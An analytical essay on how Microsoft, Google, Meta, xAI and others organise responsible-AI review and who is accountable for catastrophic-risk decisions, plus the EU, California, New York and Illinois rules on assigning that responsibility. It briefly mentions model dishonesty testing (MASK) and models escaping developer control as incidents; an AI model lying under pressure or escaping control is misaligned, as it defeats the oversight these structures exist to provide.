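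In response to the review's requirements, the team left the tool off by default, labeled its drafts as AI-generated and kept each draft out of the patient's record until a radiologist had approved it. It also gave radiologists a way to report problems and documented the tool's limits. More than 100 radiologists then tried the tool on 40,000 reports in a private trial. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits. Microsoft has since made the tool available across the United States.

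The review clearly changed the product, but the acceptance rate is weak evidence that the drafts are safe. A tired radiologist may approve a wrong draft because it reads well, and the main safeguard depends on her noticing the error. Microsoft's account includes the acceptance rate, but not how many accepted drafts contained errors.

### From 300 cases a year to 450

Microsoft received 300 sensitive-use submissions in 2023 and more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. The total since 2019 rose from over 900 in the first report to over 1,900 in the latest. Generative AI accounted for nearly 70% of cases in 2023 and 77% in 2024. In the latest period, more than 30% involved agents or similar autonomous features.

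One of these was Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings for office workers. After its review, the product team required the user's approval for each action that sends or changes something, unless the user had given permission in the original instructions. That exception is convenient, but a carelessly worded instruction can remove the check.

Microsoft also put nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through a broader review in the same twelve months. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software then selects the requirements that apply to it. This is probably unavoidable at almost 50 cases a week, but a wrong answer could subject a risky product to requirements that are too light. Microsoft says it has added quality controls.

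These figures show how busy the reviewers are, but not how often they refuse. Microsoft has claimed that it declined to build and deploy some AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, but its annual case figures don't include a count of refusals. Its description of launch reviews suggests negotiation, since senior experts who find a gap work with the product's leaders to "agree on further mitigations". The reviewers can set conditions, not just give advice, but Microsoft hasn't explained whether Crampton can stop a launch if a division rejects those conditions.

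### The ethics team that Microsoft cut

Microsoft kept Crampton's office but eliminated the ethics and society team, which had a similar purpose. That team helped designers apply the company's principles to products, and in 2020 it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022 and eliminated it on 6 March 2023, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

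After the first cut, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that the pressure from Scott and chief executive Satya Nadella to get OpenAI's models to customers was "very very high". Scott also co-led the Responsible AI Council. A council leader who wants to ship quickly has a reason to prefer an easy review, though he may still run a good one.

The team had warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written prompts, could copy living artists' styles almost perfectly. The team suggested blocking the artists' names. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking them. Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the team's concerns.

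Microsoft replied to the criticism by pointing out that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over six years, both in product teams and in Crampton's office. Crampton announced further hiring that May, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023). By the end of the year, Microsoft counted over 400 people in its responsible AI community, up from 350 six months earlier. Since this community includes people in product teams, its growth is compatible with the loss that former employees described. They valued a team that could turn general principles into design decisions, and more people spread across the company may not do that as well.

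### Google's responsible innovation team

Jen Gennai, Google's closest counterpart to Crampton, co-wrote its AI Principles and in 2018 founded the Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against them, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. The team was part of the compliance office in Google's global affairs division. It carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot, according to a Wired report relayed by OODA Loop. That is more than Microsoft's 300 sensitive-use cases that year, although the two companies may have counted different things.

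In early 2024 Gennai suddenly left the role, and Google split up her team of about 30 people. About 10% stayed, while the rest moved to trust and safety, the group that fights abuse of Google's services, according to BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*. Sara Tangdall, the team's lead ethics specialist, left for Salesforce the same month. BTW Media found no reports of layoffs. A Google spokesperson said the change would strengthen and expand the work, but declined to say who would manage the reviews. The reviews passed to an existing department, and Google did not publicly name a successor to Gennai.

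In February 2021, after the disputed departure of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, Google put a separate group of responsible AI researchers under Marian Croak, an engineering executive (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). In April 2024 Google moved its responsible AI research teams to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled" (Google, *Building for our AI future*). It promised that the changes would create clearer accountability.

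The AI Principles that Google's reviewers apply originally listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 Google replaced the list with broader commitments to human oversight, due diligence and respect for international law and human rights. Reviewers could no longer cite a specific ban on weapons and had to argue from general principles instead. Anthropic's rewrite of its policy a year later had a similar effect.

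In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its technology, and several employees publicly said they had resigned over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Google's old principles might not have prevented the deal, since they explicitly allowed many kinds of military work. But they would have given reviewers and staff a clearer test of which military uses were allowed.

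In late August 2026, Google was about to transfer a 90-person AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Some members feared losing independence and access to the people developing Gemini. Google refused requests to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind. It replied that bringing its responsibility teams together would strengthen their influence on the safety of its models and products.

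Google had given almost the opposite reason in 2024, when it wanted responsible AI researchers closer to the models. Either arrangement can be defended, but a team that has to rebuild its working relationships every two years will probably struggle to influence launches under both. Gennai's team no longer exists, but experts still review Google's AI launches against its responsibility standards, according to Google (2026).

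### Meta: from a team to a questionnaire

Meta started its responsible AI team in 2019, when the company was still called Facebook. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, one of the team's early leaders, later became OpenAI's second head of preparedness. In 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that the team had focused on bias in algorithms rather than on misinformation, which was harder to tackle without reducing user engagement. Business Insider later reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments over its proposals.

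In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta was breaking up the team. Most members joined the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI and that the staff would still support this work across the company. As at Google, nobody lost their job as an immediate result, but the staff now worked for the managers whose products they might have to criticize.

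Meta also had a separate system of risk reviews, in which staff checked new features on Facebook, Instagram and its other services for problems such as privacy violations and harm to children. In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, listing the risks and the requirements to meet before launch. People would review a project if it raised new risks or if the product team asked them to.

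Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would still use human experts for new and complex problems. The documents NPR saw suggested a wider plan, since Meta was considering automation in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Both accounts could be true if most decisions in those areas are too minor to need a committee, such as changing the color of a button on a teenager's account. Much depends on who classifies a change as low-risk, and a product team in a hurry is poorly suited to do it.

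Microsoft's questionnaire sorts cases in a similar way to Meta's planned system. Microsoft says its software selects the requirements, while experts still review high-impact cases. Meta's software would usually make the decision as well, according to NPR.

Meta also signed the White House Accord of September 2026, but it could assign the internal oversight promised there to existing staff.

### Why one office lasted

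| | Microsoft | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original office | Office of Responsible AI | Responsible Innovation team | Responsible AI team |
| Say over products | Sets conditions for sensitive uses; right to stop a launch unclear | Reviewed projects against the AI Principles; right to stop a launch unclear | Proposed changes and negotiated with other departments |
| Staff | Over 400 in the wider community at the end of 2023 | About 30 before the 2024 split; 90 in the team moved in 2026 | No reliable figure |
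| Reporting line | Council led by the president and chief technology officer, with updates to a board committee | Global affairs | Product and infrastructure groups after 2023 |
| What happened to it | Same leader since 2019 | Split in 2024, with most staff moved to trust and safety | Dispersed in 2023 |

Microsoft's office lasted, and it runs a formal process that employees must use. The ethics and society team had no such process, so Microsoft could eliminate it without changing how it approved products. But Google's team wasn't saved by running hundreds of reviews a year, so a formal process alone probably doesn't explain why Microsoft's office lasted.

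Microsoft's customers may better explain why it funds its responsible AI office. Nearly 30% of recent sensitive-use cases were custom projects for customers. About a fifth of those projects were in healthcare and life sciences, and a tenth were in financial services. Buyers in such regulated fields want evidence that a product is safe, so an office that produces this evidence helps sell products. It also helps the company comply with laws such as the EU AI Act. These benefits give Microsoft reason to keep funding the office, but not to uphold a decision to cancel a profitable product.

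### What these offices cover of catastrophic risk

Reviewers of sensitive uses consider whom a product could harm, while testers for catastrophic risk examine what anyone could do with the underlying model. Smart Impression, the tool for radiologists, could meet every condition its reviewers set even if its model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. Another product built on that model might then be unsafe, even though the radiologists' tool was safe.

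Microsoft covers the second question with its frontier safety framework, which it has connected to the Responsible AI Standard so that teams building the most capable models meet the same requirements under both. In a filing published in OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a frontier risk that it couldn't sufficiently reduce. In early 2026 it updated the framework to explain how it tracks harmful manipulation and loss of control, but said this didn't change its operational policy. Crampton's office is therefore connected to catastrophic risk, but these documents don't show that she would decide on a pause.

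Meta also has a frontier safety framework, separate from its product reviews. The questionnaire used in those reviews would be a poor substitute for the framework, because a product team can report only the dangers it knows about. If nobody has tested whether a new model can plan a cyberattack, the team may honestly answer that it has no reason for concern.

At Google, the 90-person team that was to leave DeepMind both studied how chatbots affect users psychologically and tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers. Access to developers is especially important for those tests because a model's abilities can change during training, and testers need to know which version to examine. If the team now sees models later than it used to, Google might not find a dangerous ability until a launch is already scheduled.

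## Who names an officer for catastrophic risk, and who does not

Microsoft has had the same responsible AI chief for seven years, but outsiders can't tell who at the company would stop a model that could help start a pandemic. Several other frontier developers also don't make clear who would do this. Anthropic is the clearest exception because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer, although its policy doesn't name the person who holds the post.

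| Company | Named person | Title in the policy | Decision right | Who can overrule | Date of the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not in the policy; Jared Kaplan since October 2024, if still in post | Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves Risk Reports jointly with the chief executive | Not specified | 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | None | Chief executive or a delegate | Approves alone | The board | April 2025 |
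| Google DeepMind | None | "Appropriate governance function" | Approves external release of models at a critical level, except small trials | Not specified | 17 April 2026 |
| xAI | None | "Risk owners" | None stated | Not specified | 30 June 2026 |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton is chief responsible AI officer, but her say over frontier models is unclear | Not established | Not established | Not established | February 2026 |
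| Meta | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | 8 April 2026 |
| Amazon and Nvidia | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | By early 2026 |
| Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

"Not established" means that the answer is open, and the company's policy may still name an officer. Even "none" doesn't prove that nobody is in charge. Large companies usually keep a delegation of authority, an internal list of who may sign which decisions, such as contracts above a certain value. xAI could have a similar list for dangerous models, so that its engineers know whom to call, and never publish it.

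The table can also make a company look better than it is, since a post with a published title may be vacant. OpenAI's head of preparedness post, for example, has repeatedly been vacant. Anthropic's policy gives its officer the right to refuse a Risk Report, but the policy's text doesn't show whether he would dare to use it.

Using a title instead of a name in a policy is sensible, because a name would go out of date with each resignation. The company can publish the name somewhere easier to update. For xAI, outsiders have neither a name nor a title senior enough to identify one person.

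### xAI's risk owners

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, once seemed likely to appoint several accountable people. In a draft framework dated 20 February 2025, xAI (2025) announced that it intended "to designate risk owners", for instance one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A risk owner is a named person who must manage one particular risk. If an engineer found that Grok had begun to answer questions about growing viruses, she would know whose problem it was.

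The plan had two weaknesses. The owners would be responsible for reducing risks, but xAI didn't give them the right to approve or stop a release. And because each area would have a separate owner, nobody would have to consider a danger that combined two areas. OpenAI created the same problem when it divided its preparedness work in 2026.

xAI then made the promise vaguer. It had planned to update the draft within three months, but the finished version is dated 20 August, six months later. In it, xAI (2025) wrote of "the approach of designating risk owners" and dropped the three areas. On 31 December, xAI (2025) gave the owners more to do. They now had to watch for critical incidents and carry out periodic audits to enforce the framework. This was the most demanding version of the job, but also an awkward one, because an owner who audits the handling of her own risk is checking her own work.

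The newest edition (xAI, 2026) took effect on 30 June 2026. It still provides for owners, now in the section on incident reporting, but leaves out the audits. xAI doesn't appear to have published any owner's name or explained who appoints them.

The June edition is no clearer about who approves a model. xAI promises to proceed only if a model's risks "are determined to be acceptable", but does not say who determines this. It adds that the "final decision" reflects an overall judgment of the evidence. That judgment matters more than it used to, because the June edition omits two numerical limits for release that xAI had set in August 2025. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and their dishonesty rate had to stay below one half on MASK, a test that compares a model's neutral answers with those it gives under pressure to lie. The second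 limit was very lax, but a risk owner could at least have pointed to a score and objected that the model had failed.

xAI also softened its emergency powers. In the draft, it "would" temporarily shut down a system if leaving it running made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely. Since August 2025 it "may" do so. This is a right to stop a model already in use, which is valuable, but xAI hasn't assigned it to anyone. A risk owner who saw an attack unfolding at three in the morning might have the duty to notice it and still need to find somebody with the authority to act.

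### Who led safety at xAI

The most senior person known to have led AI safety at xAI was Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and University of Toronto professor. He announced his departure on 10 February 2026, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI's Founding Team* (2026), and xAI does not appear to have named a successor. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, remained as a safety adviser, but an adviser with another full-time job cannot replace an executive who is accountable for the result.

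Ba had few people to lead. For most of 2025, the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had only two or three members, according to two people quoted in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Choosing a different owner from this team for each of the three areas in xAI's draft would have required every member, though the owners may have come from other departments.

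In early December 2025, three senior xAI employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behavior announced that they were leaving. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* identifies them as Vincent Stark, Norman Mu and Alex Chen, and reports that none of them gave a reason. Intelligibberish is a little-known website, but the Post's reporting supports the number and timing of the departures. The three would have been obvious candidates for risk owners, and xAI had just lost them, or was about to lose them, when it expanded the owners' duties at the end of the month.

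Fortune (2026) reported that xAI's general counsel, chief financial officer and head of product engineering were also among those who had left over the previous year. The general counsel's departure matters because the company now relies on "legal and compliance reviews" to check that its risk managers follow the framework.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI, and by 11 October it had become SpaceX Super Intelligence, as iXBT's *Теперь не SpaceXAI, а SpaceX Super Intelligence* (2026) reported. SpaceX could appoint a safety executive or give its own board a say over releases, but the June framework, issued in the name of xAI LLC, doesn't identify anyone at either company who can overrule a decision about a model.

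### The Grok image scandal

An episode at xAI in the winter of 2025–2026 suggests how much difference a risk owner could have made. In December, the company built its image-editing tools into X, Musk's social network, so anyone with an account could alter a photograph of a real person. Users soon had Grok "undress" women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations.

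Safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that the staff struggled to work out which xAI team to contact. A list of risk owners would have solved this problem if xAI had included such images among the risks.

Naming an owner probably wouldn't have been enough. The managers had already heard the warnings, so the company's main failure was not acting on them. Musk was pressing staff to make Grok more popular and promoted a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot. An owner who could only recommend a stricter filter would have had to persuade him, but one with the right to stop the launch could have delayed it until he overruled her, which would have made him take responsibility for the decision.

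Sexualized images are also not the kind of catastrophe that xAI's risk owners were originally meant to prevent. A company could handle them badly and still be careful about biological weapons. But in August 2025 xAI cited Grok's presence on X as a strength of its safety work, writing that it monitored public conversations with the chatbot and responded rapidly to risks like those in its framework. By then, users had complained that Grok was undressing women in photographs, including in a June post with more than 27 million views. Six months after that post, xAI made the tools available to everyone on X. If it reacted this slowly to a problem in public view, we should be cautious about relying on the same monitoring for dangers that are harder to see.

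A former engineer's lawsuit raises doubts about another xAI promise, that employees could report breaches of its framework anonymously and be protected from retaliation. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports Devin Kim's claims that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors about Grok's safety and that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he could give a planned presentation to its leadership. xAI had made the promise only weeks before the firing. Kim's claims are allegations, and complaining openly to a supervisor is different from filing an anonymous report. If he is right, though, a risk owner at xAI would have had good reason to fear reporting bad news to its leadership.

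Futurism's *Safety Last* relays harsher comments that other former employees made to The Verge. One called safety a "dead org" at xAI, and another said there was "zero safety whatsoever". The second claim is too strong if taken literally, since xAI had safety staff, however few. After the scandal it tried to recruit more, including someone to build software that detects abuse, spam and threats to children. That job would be useful, but it is technical and wouldn't fill the gap Ba left.

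### Meta's Muse models and Microsoft's two tracks

Meta replaced its earlier framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April 2026, when it published safety results for its new model, Muse Spark. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new framework as significantly updated and more rigorous. The framework focuses on catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. xAI had once proposed separate owners for almost the same three areas.

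It mattered who decided whether to release Muse Spark. Before Meta added safeguards, its testers judged that the model's chemical and biological abilities probably put it in the framework's "high risk" category. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes several layers of protection, cites the model's high rate of refusing dangerous requests in tests, and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company wrote, "We therefore release Muse Spark".

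The evidence may well justify that conclusion. But a refusal rate alone can't establish whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because someone has to decide how many failures are tolerable when each could help a person make a weapon. Meta's "we" might refer to a safety committee, the executive in charge of the Muse models or Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Each would have different reasons to accept the risk. Meta's results appear consistent with its framework, but it is unclear who is accountable for the decision.

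Under its February 2026 framework, Microsoft first classifies its models, applying special requirements to the most capable and leaving the rest to its broader AI governance program. The company says this helps it find powerful models before they become dangerous without burdening ordinary ones. This is efficient, but as with the company's product questionnaire, a wrong classification could exempt a powerful model from the stricter review.

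Crampton's office could do the sorting, since it already runs Microsoft's other AI reviews, but its role in frontier risk is unclear. The company expects to revise the framework significantly over time, and a revision could state who makes the final decision.

### Amazon, Nvidia, Mistral and the Chinese developers

Amazon and Nvidia have both published frameworks and are among twelve companies listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Few frameworks include a dedicated officer for catastrophic risk, so one at either company would be unusual. Both companies have large businesses outside AI models, so a senior executive there might decide on a release while also handling many unrelated duties.

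METR's list doesn't include Mistral, a French developer, or the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. The absence of Mistral and Zhipu is surprising because they were among the first to sign the Seoul commitments and so should have published a framework by February 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the original signatories and had made no such promise at that time. Nvidia wasn't an original signatory either, but it published a framework, so signing early did not reliably predict which companies would publish one.

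The list includes versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies that the companies have since replaced, so it dates from late 2025 or early 2026. Mistral or Zhipu may have published a framework since then, or METR may have missed one. A developer could also have appointed a responsible executive without publishing a framework.

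## Laws that require companies to assign responsibility

The Seoul commitments carried no penalties, so a company that never published a framework risked only its reputation. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have binding laws on catastrophic risk from AI models, although New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws clearly requires a company to name its safety executive publicly. The EU comes closest to requiring companies to have such an executive, through a voluntary code that they can follow to show that they comply with the law.

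### The EU's four responsibilities

The EU AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, its term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to a summary by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act doesn't specify who inside the company must carry out these duties.

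The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, gives more detail. In Commitment 8, companies that sign the Code promise to define clear responsibilities for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code, sets out a standard way to assign the four responsibilities. This arrangement looks much like the three lines of defense with a board committee above them.

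| Responsibility | What it involves | Who has it in the standard arrangement | In a company with one safety officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee or another independent body | The board's risk committee |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Top executives who run research or products | The heads of research and product |
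| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and assessing risks | At least one top executive who does not run research or products | The safety officer |
| Assurance | Showing the board whether the whole process is adequate | For example, a chief audit executive | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors if needed |

Suppose this company's filter for blocking questions about viruses fails one time in fifty. The head of research is responsible for the risk and has to get the filter fixed. The safety officer checks how the failure rate was measured and objects if the fix is too weak. The board committee questions both of them, and the auditor examines whether the reports the committee received were accurate.

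One safety officer can therefore fill one of the four roles, and the company needs other people for the rest. Under the standard arrangement, she can't also take the ownership role, because an executive who monitors systemic risk must not also run research or product development. The arrangement doesn't expressly bar her from the assurance role, but she would then be vouching for her own monitoring. Smaller companies have lighter rules and may, for example, give oversight mainly to a single director.

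The monitor must also be senior. The Code places this person in the "management body", the part of a company that sets its strategy and runs it day to day. Anthropic doesn't require this of its Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan was senior enough, but he could not be the monitor under the standard arrangement if his other job, chief science officer, includes running research. Anthropic could instead treat him as an owner of the risk and appoint someone else to monitor it. OpenAI would have the same problem with Mia Glaese, whose job covers both research and safety.

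A signatory may divide responsibilities differently from the standard arrangement if that suits its structure, but it then loses the presumption that it has complied with this part of the Code. The Code does not give the monitor a right to approve or stop a release, so a monitor who can only advise could still satisfy every requirement in the table. Signatories also promise appropriate staff, money, information and computing power for each role, which should at least give the monitor the means to advise well.

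Outsiders may not learn who has these roles. The framework that a signatory gives the Commission's AI Office must describe how the company allocates responsibility, but job titles would be enough, so the office may not learn anyone's name. The public gets a summarized version, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Who signed, and what the Commission can do

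By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 8. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It cannot impose these fines on the safety officer or any other employee.

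The Commission could not fine a company just for lacking a monitor, since the Code is voluntary. But a signatory that left the role empty would find it harder to argue that its risk management meets the Act's requirements. Enforcement also depends heavily on whether the AI Office has enough staff to check compliance. In 2025, the experts who led the chapter's drafting recommended that the office's AI safety unit grow to 100 staff.

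### What happened to "senior personnel"

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to designate "senior personnel" to ensure that employees and contractors followed the company's safety protocol. It would also have required a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

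A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The final text, California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. One of these is "instituting internal governance practices" to ensure that it carries out the rest. The text does not mention senior personnel.

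Naming a safety officer would be an obvious way to address that subject, but a company could equally describe a committee. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. Naming an officer alone might not be enough, because it doesn't explain how the company makes sure people follow the framework.

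The phrase lasted longer in New York, where the RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, required developers to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance" (Baker McKenzie, *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*). DLA Piper (2025) still listed this duty in December, when the governor signed the act. But she had negotiated changes with legislators, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

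The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the whole article and used California's wording on internal governance, so neither state kept the phrase "senior personnel".

The two laws differ slightly in wording, which could matter. A company in New York must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while one in California need only describe how it "approaches" them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's regulator can also write rules to implement its law. The law lets the regulator consider further publication requirements, so the regulator might be able to ask companies who is in charge without new legislation.

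Illinois seems to have followed the same model with SB 315, enacted in the summer of 2026. A company's framework must address internal governance, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this requirement as covering the company's practices for ensuring that it implements the framework. The company can probably choose whether to give responsibility to an officer or a committee.

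The bigger change in Illinois is that large developers must have a yearly independent audit from 2028, with rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor who compares a company's framework with what the company does should notice if a post described in it has been empty for ten months. The law also requires that the audit report be published. These requirements may do more to keep a post filled than the lost phrase, which required companies to designate somebody but gave that person no powers.

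Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI, including accountability and governance, and found only partial or vague agreement. That finding seems fair on the narrower question of who is responsible, because California requires companies to disclose a good deal about their procedures but doesn't require them to identify anyone who is accountable for a bad release.

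### How a voluntary post can become binding

SB 53 gives legal force to some promises companies make voluntarily. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York limits penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

If a company's framework requires its safety officer to approve every release and the company releases a model while the post is vacant, the attorney general could sue. The company could avoid a lawsuit by removing the approval requirement from the framework beforehand, but it would have to publish the change within 30 days and justify it.

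These laws give companies a reason to be vague about who is responsible. Google DeepMind, for example, refers to approval by an "appropriate governance function". Nobody outside the company knows what that function is, so it is hard to prove that a release lacked its approval. A company can also describe its safety officer's powers in one document and publish a different one for regulators. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, gives the head of preparedness no part in releases, so leaving that post vacant would probably not violate the framework.

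SB 53's protection for whistleblowers could help a safety executive more directly. It covers employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and causing a death. That description fits most safety executives. SB 53 protects them when they warn the attorney general, a federal authority or their own boss, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger.

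Suppose an officer warns the chief executive that a release would create a specific and substantial danger, and he fires her. If she shows that the warning contributed to her firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. This protection is valuable for a post like Anthropic's RSO because the company's policy doesn't specify who may remove the officer. The protection is weaker if she thinks only that a model's benefits don't justify its risks, because that may not amount to such a danger.

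California's SB 53 also requires large developers to let these employees report concerns anonymously, give those who do monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine mistakenly presents anonymous reporting and the monthly and quarterly updates as ways in which Illinois goes beyond California. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

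### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 asks for a structure similar to the EU's but has no legal force. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes duties that match three of the Code's four responsibilities: monitoring for the internal team, assurance for the external auditor and oversight for the board committee. The accord leaves out the fourth, ownership, so it makes no executive responsible for the risks that the internal team is supposed to control.

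Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to set dates, as Reuters reported from a White House statement. The companies agreed to the following:

- By 31 December 2026, they will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for the controls and "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance.

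Companies do not have to name an executive by either date. A company could assign the internal team to its head of research, which the EU's standard arrangement would not allow for a monitor. It could also put no one above middle management in charge of the team. The wording on the board committee is weaker than the rest, since a company that aims to hold a meeting and fails has arguably kept its promise.

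Five chief executives and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord. Signing put their reputations at stake, but doesn't make any of them answerable to a regulator if the controls fail.

Critics doubt that such a structure can work without outside enforcement. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, told the Associated Press that internal teams and hired evaluators can come under undue pressure, according to the Los Angeles Times. Sarah Myers West, of the nonprofit AI Now, said the companies' voluntary commitments under President Biden included specific guidelines for tests, which this 308-word agreement lacks. The White House did not directly explain how it would monitor the companies. The dates set in December make it easier to see whether the companies have built the structure, but not whether its team can stop anything.

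### Naming, certifying and liability

A law can involve an individual in three ways, which debates about "accountability" often confuse. It can require the company to give the regulator a person's name. It can require a person to certify, for example, that the company ran the tests it promised. Or it can make a person liable, who may then face a fine, a ban from the industry or prison if things go wrong.

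On assigning responsibility, New York's amended act requires large developers only to name contacts who answer the regulator's questions. Before operating in the state, a developer must file a statement naming a main contact and two substitutes. The regulator publishes a list of developers but leaves out these contacts, who could be junior lawyers with no say over any model. A contact is still useful in an emergency. If a model escaped its developer's control and somebody died, the company would have to report it within 72 hours in New York, ten days in the EU and 15 days in California.

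| Rule | Must the company designate a person? | Does the regulator get a name? | Must a person certify? | Who faces the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, in the standard arrangement | Not necessarily | No | The company, under the AI Act |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, "senior personnel" | Yes, from the signed statement | Yes | The company |
| SB 53 | No | No | No | The company |
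| RAISE Act, as amended | Only as contacts | Yes, three contacts | No | The company |
| SB 315 | Probably not | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| White House accord | No | No | No | Nobody |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that Illinois requires developers to register with state regulators, but registration can take many forms.

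A person can be liable under general law without holding a post that a regulator has listed, as prosecutions of corporate security chiefs have shown. The UK's regime for senior bank managers goes further than any of the AI rules because it requires banks to name the responsible managers and makes them subject to personal penalties.

### Should the officer be personally liable?

The best argument for personal liability is that fines on companies may be too small to deter them. SB 53 fines developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Suppose a company would lose $20 million by delaying a launch to finish its tests, and thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught if it skips them. The expected fine for one violation would be $100,000, so the company would save money by skipping the tests. An executive who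 might lose her career over the same decision would have a stronger reason to finish them.

Liability could also strengthen a safety executive's position inside the company. If she merely dislikes a release, colleagues can tell her she is too cautious. But if signing a false statement could send her to prison, they will understand why she refuses, and the chief executive can't easily order her to sign.

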